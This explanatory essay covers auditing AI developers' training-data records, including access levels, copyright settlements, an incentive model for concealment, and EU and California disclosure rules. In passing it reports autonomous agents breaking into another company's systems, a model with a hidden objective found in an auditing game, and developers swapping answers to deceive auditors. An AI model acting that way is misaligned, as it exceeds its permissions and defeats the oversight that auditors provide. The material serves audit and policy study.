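# Auditing AI developers who gain from being hard to trace

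## What an AI audit traces and what the developer controls

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer checks whether claims about an AI system or how it was made are true. Some claims are about the system's behaviour, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Others are about its history, such as that the developer had a licence for every book it used. Claims about history are harder to check because the developer makes, keeps and can delete most of the records needed to verify them.

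Some developers gain from gaps in those records. A company that cannot list its training data is harder to sue over it. California's AB 2013 requires makers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that an honest summary can lead to copyright and privacy suits that cost far more than the penalty for publishing nothing. A developer may also benefit from hiding which earlier model it built on, or from blocking tests that would show what its model has stored.

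### From web page to released model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developer published nearly everything about it. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the models' development.

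The team first collected the data. About three quarters of the text for the main training run came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from which the team took 252.6 billion documents. The team also ran its own crawler for academic papers, which collected 238 million PDFs. The crawler identified itself as AI2Bot, followed robots.txt (the file where a site's owner lists pages crawlers should not visit) and skipped paywalled pages. A full record of this stage would give each document's address, the date of the visit and the terms of use. Others may also hold parts of this record. Common Crawl has its archive, a publisher's server logs can show visits from a crawler that identifies itself, and a data vendor has the contract and the invoice.

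Filters for spam, length and language cut the web documents to about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Roughly 3 billion went into the final mix, so at most one in eighty of the web documents gathered reached the model. An auditor who sees only the final dataset cannot tell what the developer copied and then discarded, which matters if the complaint is about the copying. When several pages were near-copies, the team kept the one crawled most recently, so the surviving address may belong to a repost rather than the original publisher. Usually only the developer has the records of this stage, which are the filtering code, its settings and the counts.

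The main run then trained the model on more than five trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), followed by shorter runs on selected material and long documents. The useful records from these runs are the order of the documents, the settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints and logs, though they describe their published data mixes as reconstructions of what the runs sampled. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a more exact record, with 386 saved training states, the data order and an index of documents, so that anyone can regenerate the data behind any step. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, with checkpoints and data mixtures from every major stage. Both come from projects that set out to be open, so they show that such records can exist but not whether a given commercial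 developer kept any.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant or a step-by-step reasoner. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned its reasoning version on about 2.3 million examples, and other companies' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the worked answers. A careful developer would record which model or human labeller produced each example. Outsiders may hold part of this record too, because a company that sells access to a model can log its customers' requests. OpenAI, for example, may have logs of Olmo 3's developers using GPT-4.1 to write tests for checking code.

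Once an open model such as Olmo 3 is released, anyone can download its weights, keep a copy and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Most leading commercial developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and filter customers' questions, the model's answers or both. An auditor then needs a dated log of which weights and filters were running, and only the developer and perhaps its cloud host can have it. That log goes out of date quickly, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

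### Provenance, lineage and memorization

Provenance is the record of where training data came from, how the developer obtained it and under what terms. For a PDF in Olmo 3's training data, it would include the web address, the date AI2Bot fetched the file and the paper's licence.

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models that its developer copied, fine-tuned, merged or distilled to make it. The model list in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives a short lineage for the chatbot Zephyr-7B-β, from Mistral's base model Mistral-7B to a fine-tuned version of it and then to Zephyr. The chain branches when a developer merges models. For example, one stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model is a weighted average of two checkpoints that the team had trained at different learning rates.

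Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on QwQ-32B's solutions to mathematics problems. Distillation doesn't copy any weights, so comparing the two models' weights may show no relation between them.

Memorization is the storage of specific training text in a model's weights, and extraction is getting the model to output that text verbatim or nearly so. If someone types the first line of a sonnet and the model supplies the other thirteen word for word, that person has extracted the poem. Failure to extract a text proves little because, as Shen and colleagues stress, a model can memorize a text without regurgitating it, and even a determined attacker cannot extract everything in the training set. They also cite work in which models produced passages verbatim that were not in the training data, so auditors need to check successful extractions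 too. Auditors can also use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. They might check whether a model predicts a newspaper's old articles suspiciously better than similar articles published after training ended.

### What each kind of access can settle

What an audit can settle depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access and sets out which tests each one allows. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and see the answers. An auditor with white-box access can also see the weights and everything the model computes with them. Many levels of access fall between these two, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each word. The paper uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents,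 code, training data and internal test results, and this extends naturally to the staff who can explain them.

An auditor with black-box access can show that a system does something, such as reproduce a chapter verbatim, but cannot show that it never does, because no finite number of queries covers every possible input. The auditor also cannot distinguish the model's behavior from that of the filters around it. When a chatbot declines to continue a novel, the model may not have memorized the text, or a filter may be blocking it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

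Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues are less critical of black-box access. In *Auditing AI*, they compare it to crash-testing a car and consider it more than enough in many cases. The disagreement is partly about which claim the auditor is checking, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much that matters in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what information each received. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than internal access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. But internal access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who had answered a query with the classifier's response to some other input. The researchers built the classifiers themselves and kept them small, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a large language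 model. The direction of the effects is still what one would expect, because an auditor can judge an honest developer's system from its behaviour, but a dishonest developer controls the behaviour the auditor sees.

With the weights, an auditor can run the model without its filters, inspect its internal computations, and compare it with a suspected ancestor. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which sometimes brings back abilities the developer had trained it to suppress. But the weights do not record whether the developer bought a book or took it from a pirate site, and having one set of weights does not show that customers are using the same set. Developers object that weights may leak. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can run almost any analysis through a controlled interface on the developer's own servers, without being able to copy the model, although they concede that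 designing such interfaces well is an open problem.

Auditors can establish provenance directly only through documents and staff. Shen and colleagues observe that querying a system cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer accurately reported its data workers' pay. But documents are weak evidence of how a system behaves, because the same training data can yield a discriminatory hiring tool or a fair one, as Cen and colleagues note. Documents also come from the party under audit, and a written procedure may differ from what people did, so interviews help. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists interviews, walkthroughs and incident records as the evidence on whether controls work in practice, and holds that below some minimum of access an auditor can offer only limited assurance.

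Different kinds of access work best together. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Time also matters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat it as a separate dimension of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

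### Who audits

The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can formally request information from a developer, and since August 2026 developers can be fined for failing to publish the required summary of their training content. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, can expose more of a company's files, but a claimant must first show enough to justify the request and often needs the missing records to do so.

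Private assurance firms and non-profit evaluators work by agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that the contracts are mostly bespoke, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can shape the timing, scope and publication of the results. The terms can be very restrictive. In a 2026 case, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the only outside inquiry was a six-day visit to OpenAI's offices by three researchers. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

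Rights holders, such as authors and publishers, usually have only black-box access, but only they have both the original text and knowledge of whom they licensed it to. Academic researchers also work mostly from outside. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor sees the whole of a complex system, because internal teams have the deepest access while outsiders encounter behaviour that never appears in controlled tests.

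### Missing records, legitimate secrecy, avoidance and deception

An auditor who asks for a record and does not get it may be in any of four situations, which require different responses.

The record an auditor wants may never have existed. A small laboratory that scraped web pages years ago and saved the text without the addresses cannot now list its sources, even if it wants to. It may have been careless, and it may have broken a duty to keep records, but it isn't hiding anything.

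A developer may have a good reason to keep a record secret. Brundage and colleagues give the example of developers who withhold details of how their models might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, because publishing those details could help an attacker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds privacy and trade secrets to the interests that people weigh against transparency. A reason to keep something from the public seldom justifies keeping it from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, and financial auditors routinely read sensitive files on those terms. Citing a good reason also doesn't prove that it applies. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) accept that disclosure has real drawbacks, such as wasted effort on gaming a system and weaker rewards for innovation, but they argue that trade secrecy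 claims can shield self-serving conduct and shouldn't be believed automatically.

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a duty never arises. For example, the Olmo 3 team wanted to use a mathematics dataset called SwallowMath, which carried extra licence restrictions because its makers had generated it with Meta's Llama models. The team instead produced its own version, using the same prompt with a different model, Qwen3, and openly explained what it had done and why. Some people may dislike the result, and lawmakers may want to close the gap, but an auditor would be wrong to call the substitution fraud.

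Deception means causing someone to believe something false about the system or how it was made. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, for example, the developer swaps answers, presenting the model's reply to a different question as its reply to the auditor's. Car regulators call a similar trick a defeat device. Deception is hard to rule out. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by level of assurance, and only their highest level rules out material deception by the company. As of January 2026, they considered that level not yet feasible.

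These situations can look identical from outside. They often differ in intent, which an auditor usually has to infer. Motive is weak evidence of intent, since nearly every developer with something to lose in court has a motive to keep poor records. Tests of the finished model also help little. Cen and colleagues remark that such tests ignore the developer's intentions, while training data and procedures provide evidence of them. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about internal documents, which can show why a developer made a choice and how it reacted when its own tests found a problem. The strongest evidence tends to be a deletion soon after a demand for the files, a break with the company's normal practice that affects only the unfavorable records, different accounts given to investors and to a regulator, or messages in which staff discuss what an auditor will be able to see.

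Whether a data filter is evidence of concealment depends on what else the developer does. Before fine-tuning Olmo 3, the team filtered out examples that mentioned other model developers. This also removes traces that might reveal which models wrote the examples, as a developer hiding its use of a rival's model would want. But the filter has an ordinary purpose too: it helps keep the new model from identifying itself as another model, such as DeepSeek. Ettinger and colleagues also name the teacher models in the same account that describes the filter. If they had denied using any teacher and, a week after receiving a letter from a rival's lawyers, deleted the logs of which model wrote each example, the same filter would be evidence of concealment.

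## Estimating what a developer gains from being hard to trace

A rough estimate of what a developer gains from a missing record can help an auditor decide how hard to look for it, and help a lawmaker check whether the fine for losing it is large enough to deter the developer. The estimate indicates the strength of the developer's motive to hide records, but it does not prove that the developer hid any.

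### Where the gains come from

Avoiding copyright liability is the only gain with a public price. In July 2026 a federal judge in California gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the owners of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. The Associated Press called it the first major AI copyright settlement in *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That comes to about $3,100 per work before fees, roughly four times the $750 statutory minimum for ordinary infringement.

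The settlement paid only for works on an agreed list. A book could be on the list only if it was in the files Anthropic had downloaded and its owner had registered the copyright in time. The judge refused every request to add works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works. At the settlement's rate per book, a developer would save about $3.1 million for every thousand books that nobody could show it had copied. Anthropic is not an example of such a developer, because the two sides settled after extensive discovery and the court found that both knew the facts reasonably well. The case shows what a developer may pay when the facts come out, although the owners also kept their claims over the model's outputs and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

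Privacy claims have no comparable price, but the missing information is easy to identify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. It found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others don't say whether or how a user's deletion request reaches the training data. Someone who asks one of these companies to delete a conversation therefore can't tell whether the company will still train a model on it, and would struggle to complain if it did.

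A developer can avoid licence terms by hiding what its model derives from. A less open developer than Olmo 3's could have secretly used SwallowMath despite its licence and avoided the work of replacing it. Only seven of the 13 companies tell the public which earlier models theirs derive from. The other six may have nothing to hide, but a licensor could not tell from their documents.

Regulatory thresholds can also give developers a reason to withhold information. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). That presumption brings extra duties. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM and Writer published the computation used in their final training run, and that the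 least information was available about the models outsiders believe to be the largest. Developers may be withholding these figures to stay clear of thresholds, but there are other possible explanations. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its figure in 2025 even though the threshold gave it no reason to, since its 2024 figure was 6 × 10^23, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

Benchmark scores help sell models, and a model trained on the test questions will tend to score higher than its abilities justify. Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability results, but none of them adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A customer comparing two models can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from memorized answers. The missing figures don't show that any particular score is inflated, and an auditor would need the training data to find out.

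Protection from competitors is the gain that companies admit to most readily, and unlike the other gains, it is often legitimate. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that it was withholding proprietary information to protect its competitive position. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

### When secrecy is justified

Developers spend heavily on finding out which data to collect and how to clean it, and a rival who could read the results would get them for free. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data. If competitors could copy that work on the day of release, they could charge less than the firm that paid for it, and fewer firms would pay for such work in future. Google told Wan and colleagues that a figure for training computation may be harmless alone,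 but that a competitor who also has the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data could work out much of the company's method.

Developers also have security reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knows which websites a developer collects from can plant text on them to corrupt the next model, and Google cites this risk as a reason to withhold details of its data. Protecting personal data may be the clearest reason. A web crawl picks up people's addresses, medical questions and old arguments, and a developer that published its full training set to prove its honesty would publish all of that again.

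These reasons justify less secrecy than companies tend to claim. Trade secret law lets rivals take a product apart or come up with the same idea themselves, so a secret may not last. Neither route works well on training data, since nobody can take a chatbot apart and read off the list of documents. A developer may therefore keep its secret long after it has earned back the investment that justified it. Some secrets also took little investment, such as the use of a pirate library, which is easy to download. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a good filter, which may take months of experiments to develop.

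The audience matters even more, because publication carries a much greater risk of copying by rivals, poisoned data and exposed personal details than a confidential audit does. The risk also falls with time, since a rival gains little from the settings of a model two generations old. It is therefore useful to ask whether showing this item to this reader at this date would do the harm the developer describes.

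An auditor should expect a specific answer. Google's explanations differ from item to item, so an auditor can test them, but one sentence repeated 27 times is too general to test against any particular record. Google and Anthropic both cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclosed how they guard their weights against theft, which suggests that a careful summary can be safe even on a sensitive subject. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only company that describes its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and also lets auditors and other outside parties access it. IBM's Granite 3 8B is a small model, though, so this example doesn't prove that a frontier developer could do the same without giving up much.

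### The decision as an inequality

Suppose a developer has done something it could be sued for, and is deciding whether to hide it. Write L for what it would pay if someone traced the wrong to it, p₀ for the chance of that if it keeps honest records, and p₁ for the chance if it conceals. Concealing costs C. There is also a chance q that the authorities prove the concealment, in which case the developer pays a penalty F. A developer that cares only about money conceals if

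C + qF < (p₀ − p₁)L

The left side is the cost of concealing plus the expected penalty for it. The right side is the fall in expected liability.

Suppose a developer faces a $1.5 billion liability if it is traced, and can spend $20 million on concealment to cut the chance of being traced from 0.6 to 0.2. Its expected liability then falls by 0.4 × $1.5 billion, or $600 million. Suppose also that the penalty for concealment is 3% of the developer's $20 billion annual turnover, which is also $600 million (3% is the usual ceiling for AI Act fines on makers of general-purpose models). If q is the chance that the authorities catch the concealment, its expected cost in millions of dollars is 20 + 600q. The developer gains from concealment as long as this is less than 600, so the authorities would have to catch it about 97% of the time to remove the gain.

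The $1.5 billion matches the Anthropic settlement, but other cases could produce very different amounts. The notice sent to authors in that case listed statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work. For 482,460 works, the top of that range comes to about $72 billion, while the ordinary $750 minimum comes to about $362 million. The settlement reflects the risk that the authors might have lost at trial, so it is a fair estimate of L, the amount a developer can expect to pay once traced, rather than the most a jury could award.

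The other numbers are guesses, and the result moves a lot with them. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Fall in expected liability | Concealment stops paying if caught more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | 97% of the time |
| 100,000 works at the settlement's rate | $124 million | 17% |
| Chance of being traced falls only to 0.5 | $150 million | 22% |
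| Turnover of $100 billion | $600 million | 19% |
| Turnover of $2 billion | $600 million | never; it pays even if always caught |
| Liability of $3 billion | $1.2 billion | never; it pays even if always caught |

The last two rows matter most. With a $600 million fine, even a developer certain to be caught gains from concealment if its liability exceeds $1.55 billion, barely more than Anthropic's settlement. A fine tied to turnover also deters least when a young company has copied a lot and sold little. The 3% rate is a maximum, so actual fines may be much smaller.

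A regulator can prove that a developer wiped its download logs and still not know which books were in them. That is why the chance of tracing the original wrong can stay at 0.2 even if the developer is caught concealing 97% of the time. If proof of the wiping restored the chance of liability to 0.6, the break-even detection rate would drop from 97% to about 48%. The legal consequences of missing evidence therefore matter as much as the fine.

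C can also be zero or negative, because a developer can conceal where its documents came from by not recording it, which saves money. If C is zero in the example, concealment is profitable at any catch rate below 100%.

To use the inequality, an auditor can first estimate L by multiplying the number of works that seem to be at stake by a rate from a comparable case. F comes from the statute and the company's accounts. The probabilities are much harder to estimate because there is no reliable count of the developers who were never traced, so it is better to try a range than to rely on one figure. The formula also leaves out a lot, including that engineers may refuse to delete files, executives may fear prosecution, and a lost reputation may cost more than any fine.

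Kierans and colleagues would object that this set-up treats records as a danger, when good records can lower a developer's liability. In a negligence case, US courts ask whether a firm acted reasonably, and a developer with thorough safety documents can show that it did. They point to research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that well-documented governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This argument is persuasive for safety testing but weaker for copyright, where a log showing that a developer copied a book without permission mostly helps the author, however careful the developer was. The two views are compatible if a record's effect depends on its contents, since a developer with licences for everything wants to keep its paperwork but one with pirated books may not.

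### Why a larger penalty can mean more concealment

A long line of economic work, going back to Gary Becker in 1968, supports large fines for profitable wrongdoing, because a large fine imposed rarely can deter as well as a small one imposed often, and it saves money on policing. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added that when offenders can spend money to avoid being caught, the highest possible fine is not always the best one.

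A heavier penalty discourages an offence, but it also gives everyone who still commits it a stronger reason to hide it. Sanchirico (2006) calls this the detection avoidance principle in *Detection Avoidance*, a law review article written after the Enron accounting scandal.

The developer in the example cut its chance of being traced from 0.6 to 0.2 with its first $20 million of spending on concealment. Suppose a further $50 million, spent on scrubbing old backups and moving staff off shared chat systems, would lower the chance to 0.17. With $1.5 billion at stake, this would reduce the developer's expected liability by 0.03 × $1.5 billion, or $45 million, which is less than the measures cost. If lawmakers doubled the liability to $3 billion, the same measures would save $90 million and be worth buying. The developer would then spend $70 million on concealment instead of $20 million, and investigators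 would find it harder to trace.

Doubling the liability still means fewer developers will commit the wrong, because it raises the developer's total expected cost from $320 million to $580 million, counting liability and concealment but excluding any fine for the concealment. However, those who do commit it will leave less evidence and spend money on hiding that could have gone to something useful. How serious this is depends on the setting. Langlais extends Malik's model in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* and finds that the largest possible fine is still best if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how severely.

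Punishing the cover-up as well may not solve the problem because, as Sanchirico points out, a penalty for deleting logs is also a reason to hide the deletion, for instance by backdating a policy under which the logs would have expired anyway. A penalty for backdating is then a reason to hide the backdating, and so on without end. Penalties alone would work only if each layer of cover-up carried a heavier penalty than the layer beneath it, because a developer's gain from hiding is the penalty it escapes. Laws seldom do this. In the example, the developer faces a $600 million fine for concealing something that could cost it $1.5 billion.

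Sanchirico would keep penalties for cover-ups, but he thinks it's better to invest in reducing how much concealment each extra dollar buys. He warns that making concealment harder isn't enough, since a determined offender may just try harder. One of his examples is encouraging employees and accomplices to keep their own copies of documents, which they can later trade for lenient treatment. Shredding the firm's files then hides little. In the inequality, this pushes p₁ back up towards p₀ and gives the developer no new act to hide.

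### Why silence does not give developers away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that firms with good records will publish them and everyone will assume the worst of the rest. If so, none of this should be necessary. Others now call this argument unravelling.

Suppose developers differ in how much of their training data they had a right to use, with every share from 0 to 100% equally common, and customers pay more for a higher share. If every developer stays silent, customers assume the average, 50%, so any developer above 50% gains by publishing its true figure. The developers still silent then average 25%, so those above 25% publish too. This repeats until only the developers with the lowest shares stay silent. Customers can then infer a low share from silence, and the other developers disclose without a regulator requiring it.

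The argument holds only if disclosure costs nothing, and for AI developers it can cost a great deal. Suppose publishing costs a developer as much as it would earn from 20 extra percentage points of quality. If everyone below some share s stays silent, customers assume s/2 of them, so a developer exactly at s gains only s/2 by publishing. That covers the cost of 20 only if s is at least 40, so every developer below 40% stays silent and the unravelling stops there. At a cost of 50, nobody publishes. In practice, the cost also depends on what the developer discloses. A developer with rights to 95% of its data would impress customers by publishing that figure, but it would also alert copyright lawyers to the other 5%.

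The argument also assumes that published claims are true, or at least that customers can check them. An outsider can't check a developer's statement that it licensed all its books, so a dishonest developer can make the same statement and an honest one gains little by making it. The argument also requires customers to believe that a silent developer has an answer to give. Some developers have no answer because they never kept the records, and others have good records but a legitimate reason to keep them private. Customers therefore can't treat silence as an admission of guilt, so a guilty developer can stay silent without giving itself away.

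Giving an auditor confidential access to records weakens most of a developer's legitimate reasons for secrecy, but not its fear of what the records contain. Refusing such access is therefore more suspicious than declining to publish the records. It still doesn't prove that the records are incriminating, since the developer may doubt the auditor's security or worry that a court will later order the auditor to hand them over.

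The people with most reason to draw conclusions from a developer's silence are often not its customers. An author may care a lot about where the developer got its books, but someone asking a chatbot for a recipe probably doesn't. Where buyers care, companies disclose more, as the theory would predict. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored roughly five times as high as the rest on questions about data, computation and other inputs. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its legal risk, and IBM reminds such customers in its advertising that some rival models were trained on pirated data. Even so, Amazon, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored only 39 out of 100 overall.

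### What the Transparency Index shows

Most developers publish less of what they know than they would if silence hurt them as much as Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. The average score in the index was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and a little over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Scores for training data were among the lowest, and eight of the 13 companies earned no points on the basic properties of their data, such as its size and languages.

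Much of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from changes in the questions and in which companies were scored. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones and only nine were unchanged. Some of the new wording is stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

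The list of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI appeared for the first time and averaged under 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The researchers also wrote six of the 13 reports themselves, from public sources, because those companies did not send one. In 2024 every company had prepared its own report, which gave it a chance to release facts that no outsider could have found.

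The drop is smaller among the nine companies scored in both years. Seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16. Excluding AI21 Labs, which fell slightly, the other eight dropped by an average of just under six points, about a third of the headline figure. The stricter questions probably account for part of that drop as well, but the published scores aren't enough to work out how much.

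Changes in the questions can't explain all of the decline in disclosure, because a few companies stopped giving facts they had given before. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that heavy spending on computing leads companies to guard the details from rivals. But IBM earned all 34 points available for transparency about its model's inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and they conclude that pressures common to the whole industry can't explain so wide a gap. In its summary of the index, Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency.

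That conclusion is reasonable, but incentives still matter, because companies in the same industry can face very different ones. IBM sells to businesses that ask where the data came from. A company that sells image subscriptions to the public has fewer customers who ask and, if it copied a lot of art, more to lose by answering. The inequality therefore gives different results for the two companies, even if they don't differ in character.

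The index also counts only what companies make public. A company that scores 14 could still give a regulator every file the regulator asks for, and a company that scores well could have left its worst source off the list.

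## Checking a published account of the training data

Some developers publish a vague account of their training data because they can't give a better one. Most datasets pass through several groups before anyone trains on them. One collects the text, another cleans it, and a third merges it with other collections and uploads the result under a new name. At each step someone can drop the licence or the list of sources, and the next person often can't restore them.

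Longpre, Mahari and colleagues measured this loss in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of the licences and had an error rate above 50%. A 2024 follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source material in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer could follow the licence on the download page and still break the terms of the source material, so an auditor needs to trace those terms as well.

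Data can also pass through a university or non-profit before it reaches a developer. Shen and colleagues note that copyright law exempts some non-commercial uses. A university may therefore be free to assemble a dataset that a company could not, and anyone can download it once it is public. Most researchers share data for ordinary reasons, but an auditor who suspects that a company arranged for data to be collected this way should find out who paid for the collection and when the company first asked for it.

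Even a careful developer that uses another organization's crawl can receive material it would not have collected itself. Olmo 3's own crawler skipped paywalled pages, but most of the model's text came from the non-profit archive Common Crawl. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, cites a 2025 report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. If The Atlantic is right, paywalled articles may have reached many models whose developers never bypassed a paywall.

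### What the EU template requires

Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. The form covers all data used at every stage from the main training run to fine-tuning, whether or not it is copyrighted.

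| Part of the template | What the provider must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its name, the model versions, their EU release dates and any general-purpose model it modified | |
| Size and type | One of three size ranges for each medium, the kinds of content, the languages and the latest collection date | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
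| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the medium | Who granted the licences |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a description | Names that are not public |
| Crawled data | Crawler names, purpose, behaviour and dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
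| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that generated it, and information about any others | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or human labellers' work | |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of the filters |

The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3, trained on more than 5 trillion, would fall in the same range as a model trained on one five-thousandth as many.

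A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used in that medium. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A public collection of 500,000 pirated books, about as many as in the Anthropic settlement, would come to roughly 65 billion tokens at 130,000 tokens a book. Because that is below the threshold, the developer could describe the collection in general terms without naming it.

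The domain list has a similar gap. A large company that scraped two million domains must list the 10% that supplied the most content, or 200,000 domains, while a small company never has to list more than 1,000. A novelist's personal website would probably be on neither list. The list also covers only the provider's own crawling, so it can omit a site whose pages came from Common Crawl. The scope of the 10% rule caused confusion from the start, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

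The think tank Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for watering them down. The Commission replies that it had to protect trade secrets, and that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. The 3% rule is hard to defend on those grounds, because authors need the name of a dataset that contained their book whether it was large or small.

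Providers must publish the summary by the day they release the model, in a clearly visible place on their official website and wherever else they distribute the model. For models released before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. If providers can't recover some of the information about these older models, or could do so only with a disproportionate burden, they must state and justify the gap. Newer models get no general allowance for missing information, so a developer that stopped keeping records after August 2025 can't use the lack of records as an excuse.

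### California's "high-level summary"

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, counts twelve categories of information that it covers, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. An early version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. Shen and colleagues trace how lawmakers weakened this to "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected. Lawmakers also let developers give ranges instead of exact counts and set no standard form.

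Most of the first filings gave little detail. OpenAI said that it used public data, data from partners, material from its users, trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It had published nearly the same sentence, without the synthetic data, in its GPT-5 documentation five months earlier, and Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes that sentence in full. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Ads to YouTube, but admitted that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, but an author could not tell from any of the three filings whether a particular book was in the data.

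These filings may still comply, since the law requires only a high-level summary. If they don't, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, which is less than Anthropic paid per book in its settlement. Private claimants must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, rather than because it copied their work, and they can win only a court order or restitution.

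xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law. It argued that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and to speak against its will, in breach of the Fifth and First Amendments. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The trade secret argument is hard to square with filings like OpenAI's, which would teach a competitor almost nothing. xAI made a better point when it said that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers.

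### Which goals a disclosure can serve

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels and work out the minimum that each goal requires.

| Level | What the developer provides | A goal it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A description of the data and how the developer processed it | Choosing a product made without personal data |
| 1b | A description of how the developer got the data, including licences, vendors and workers' pay | Checking compliance with licences |
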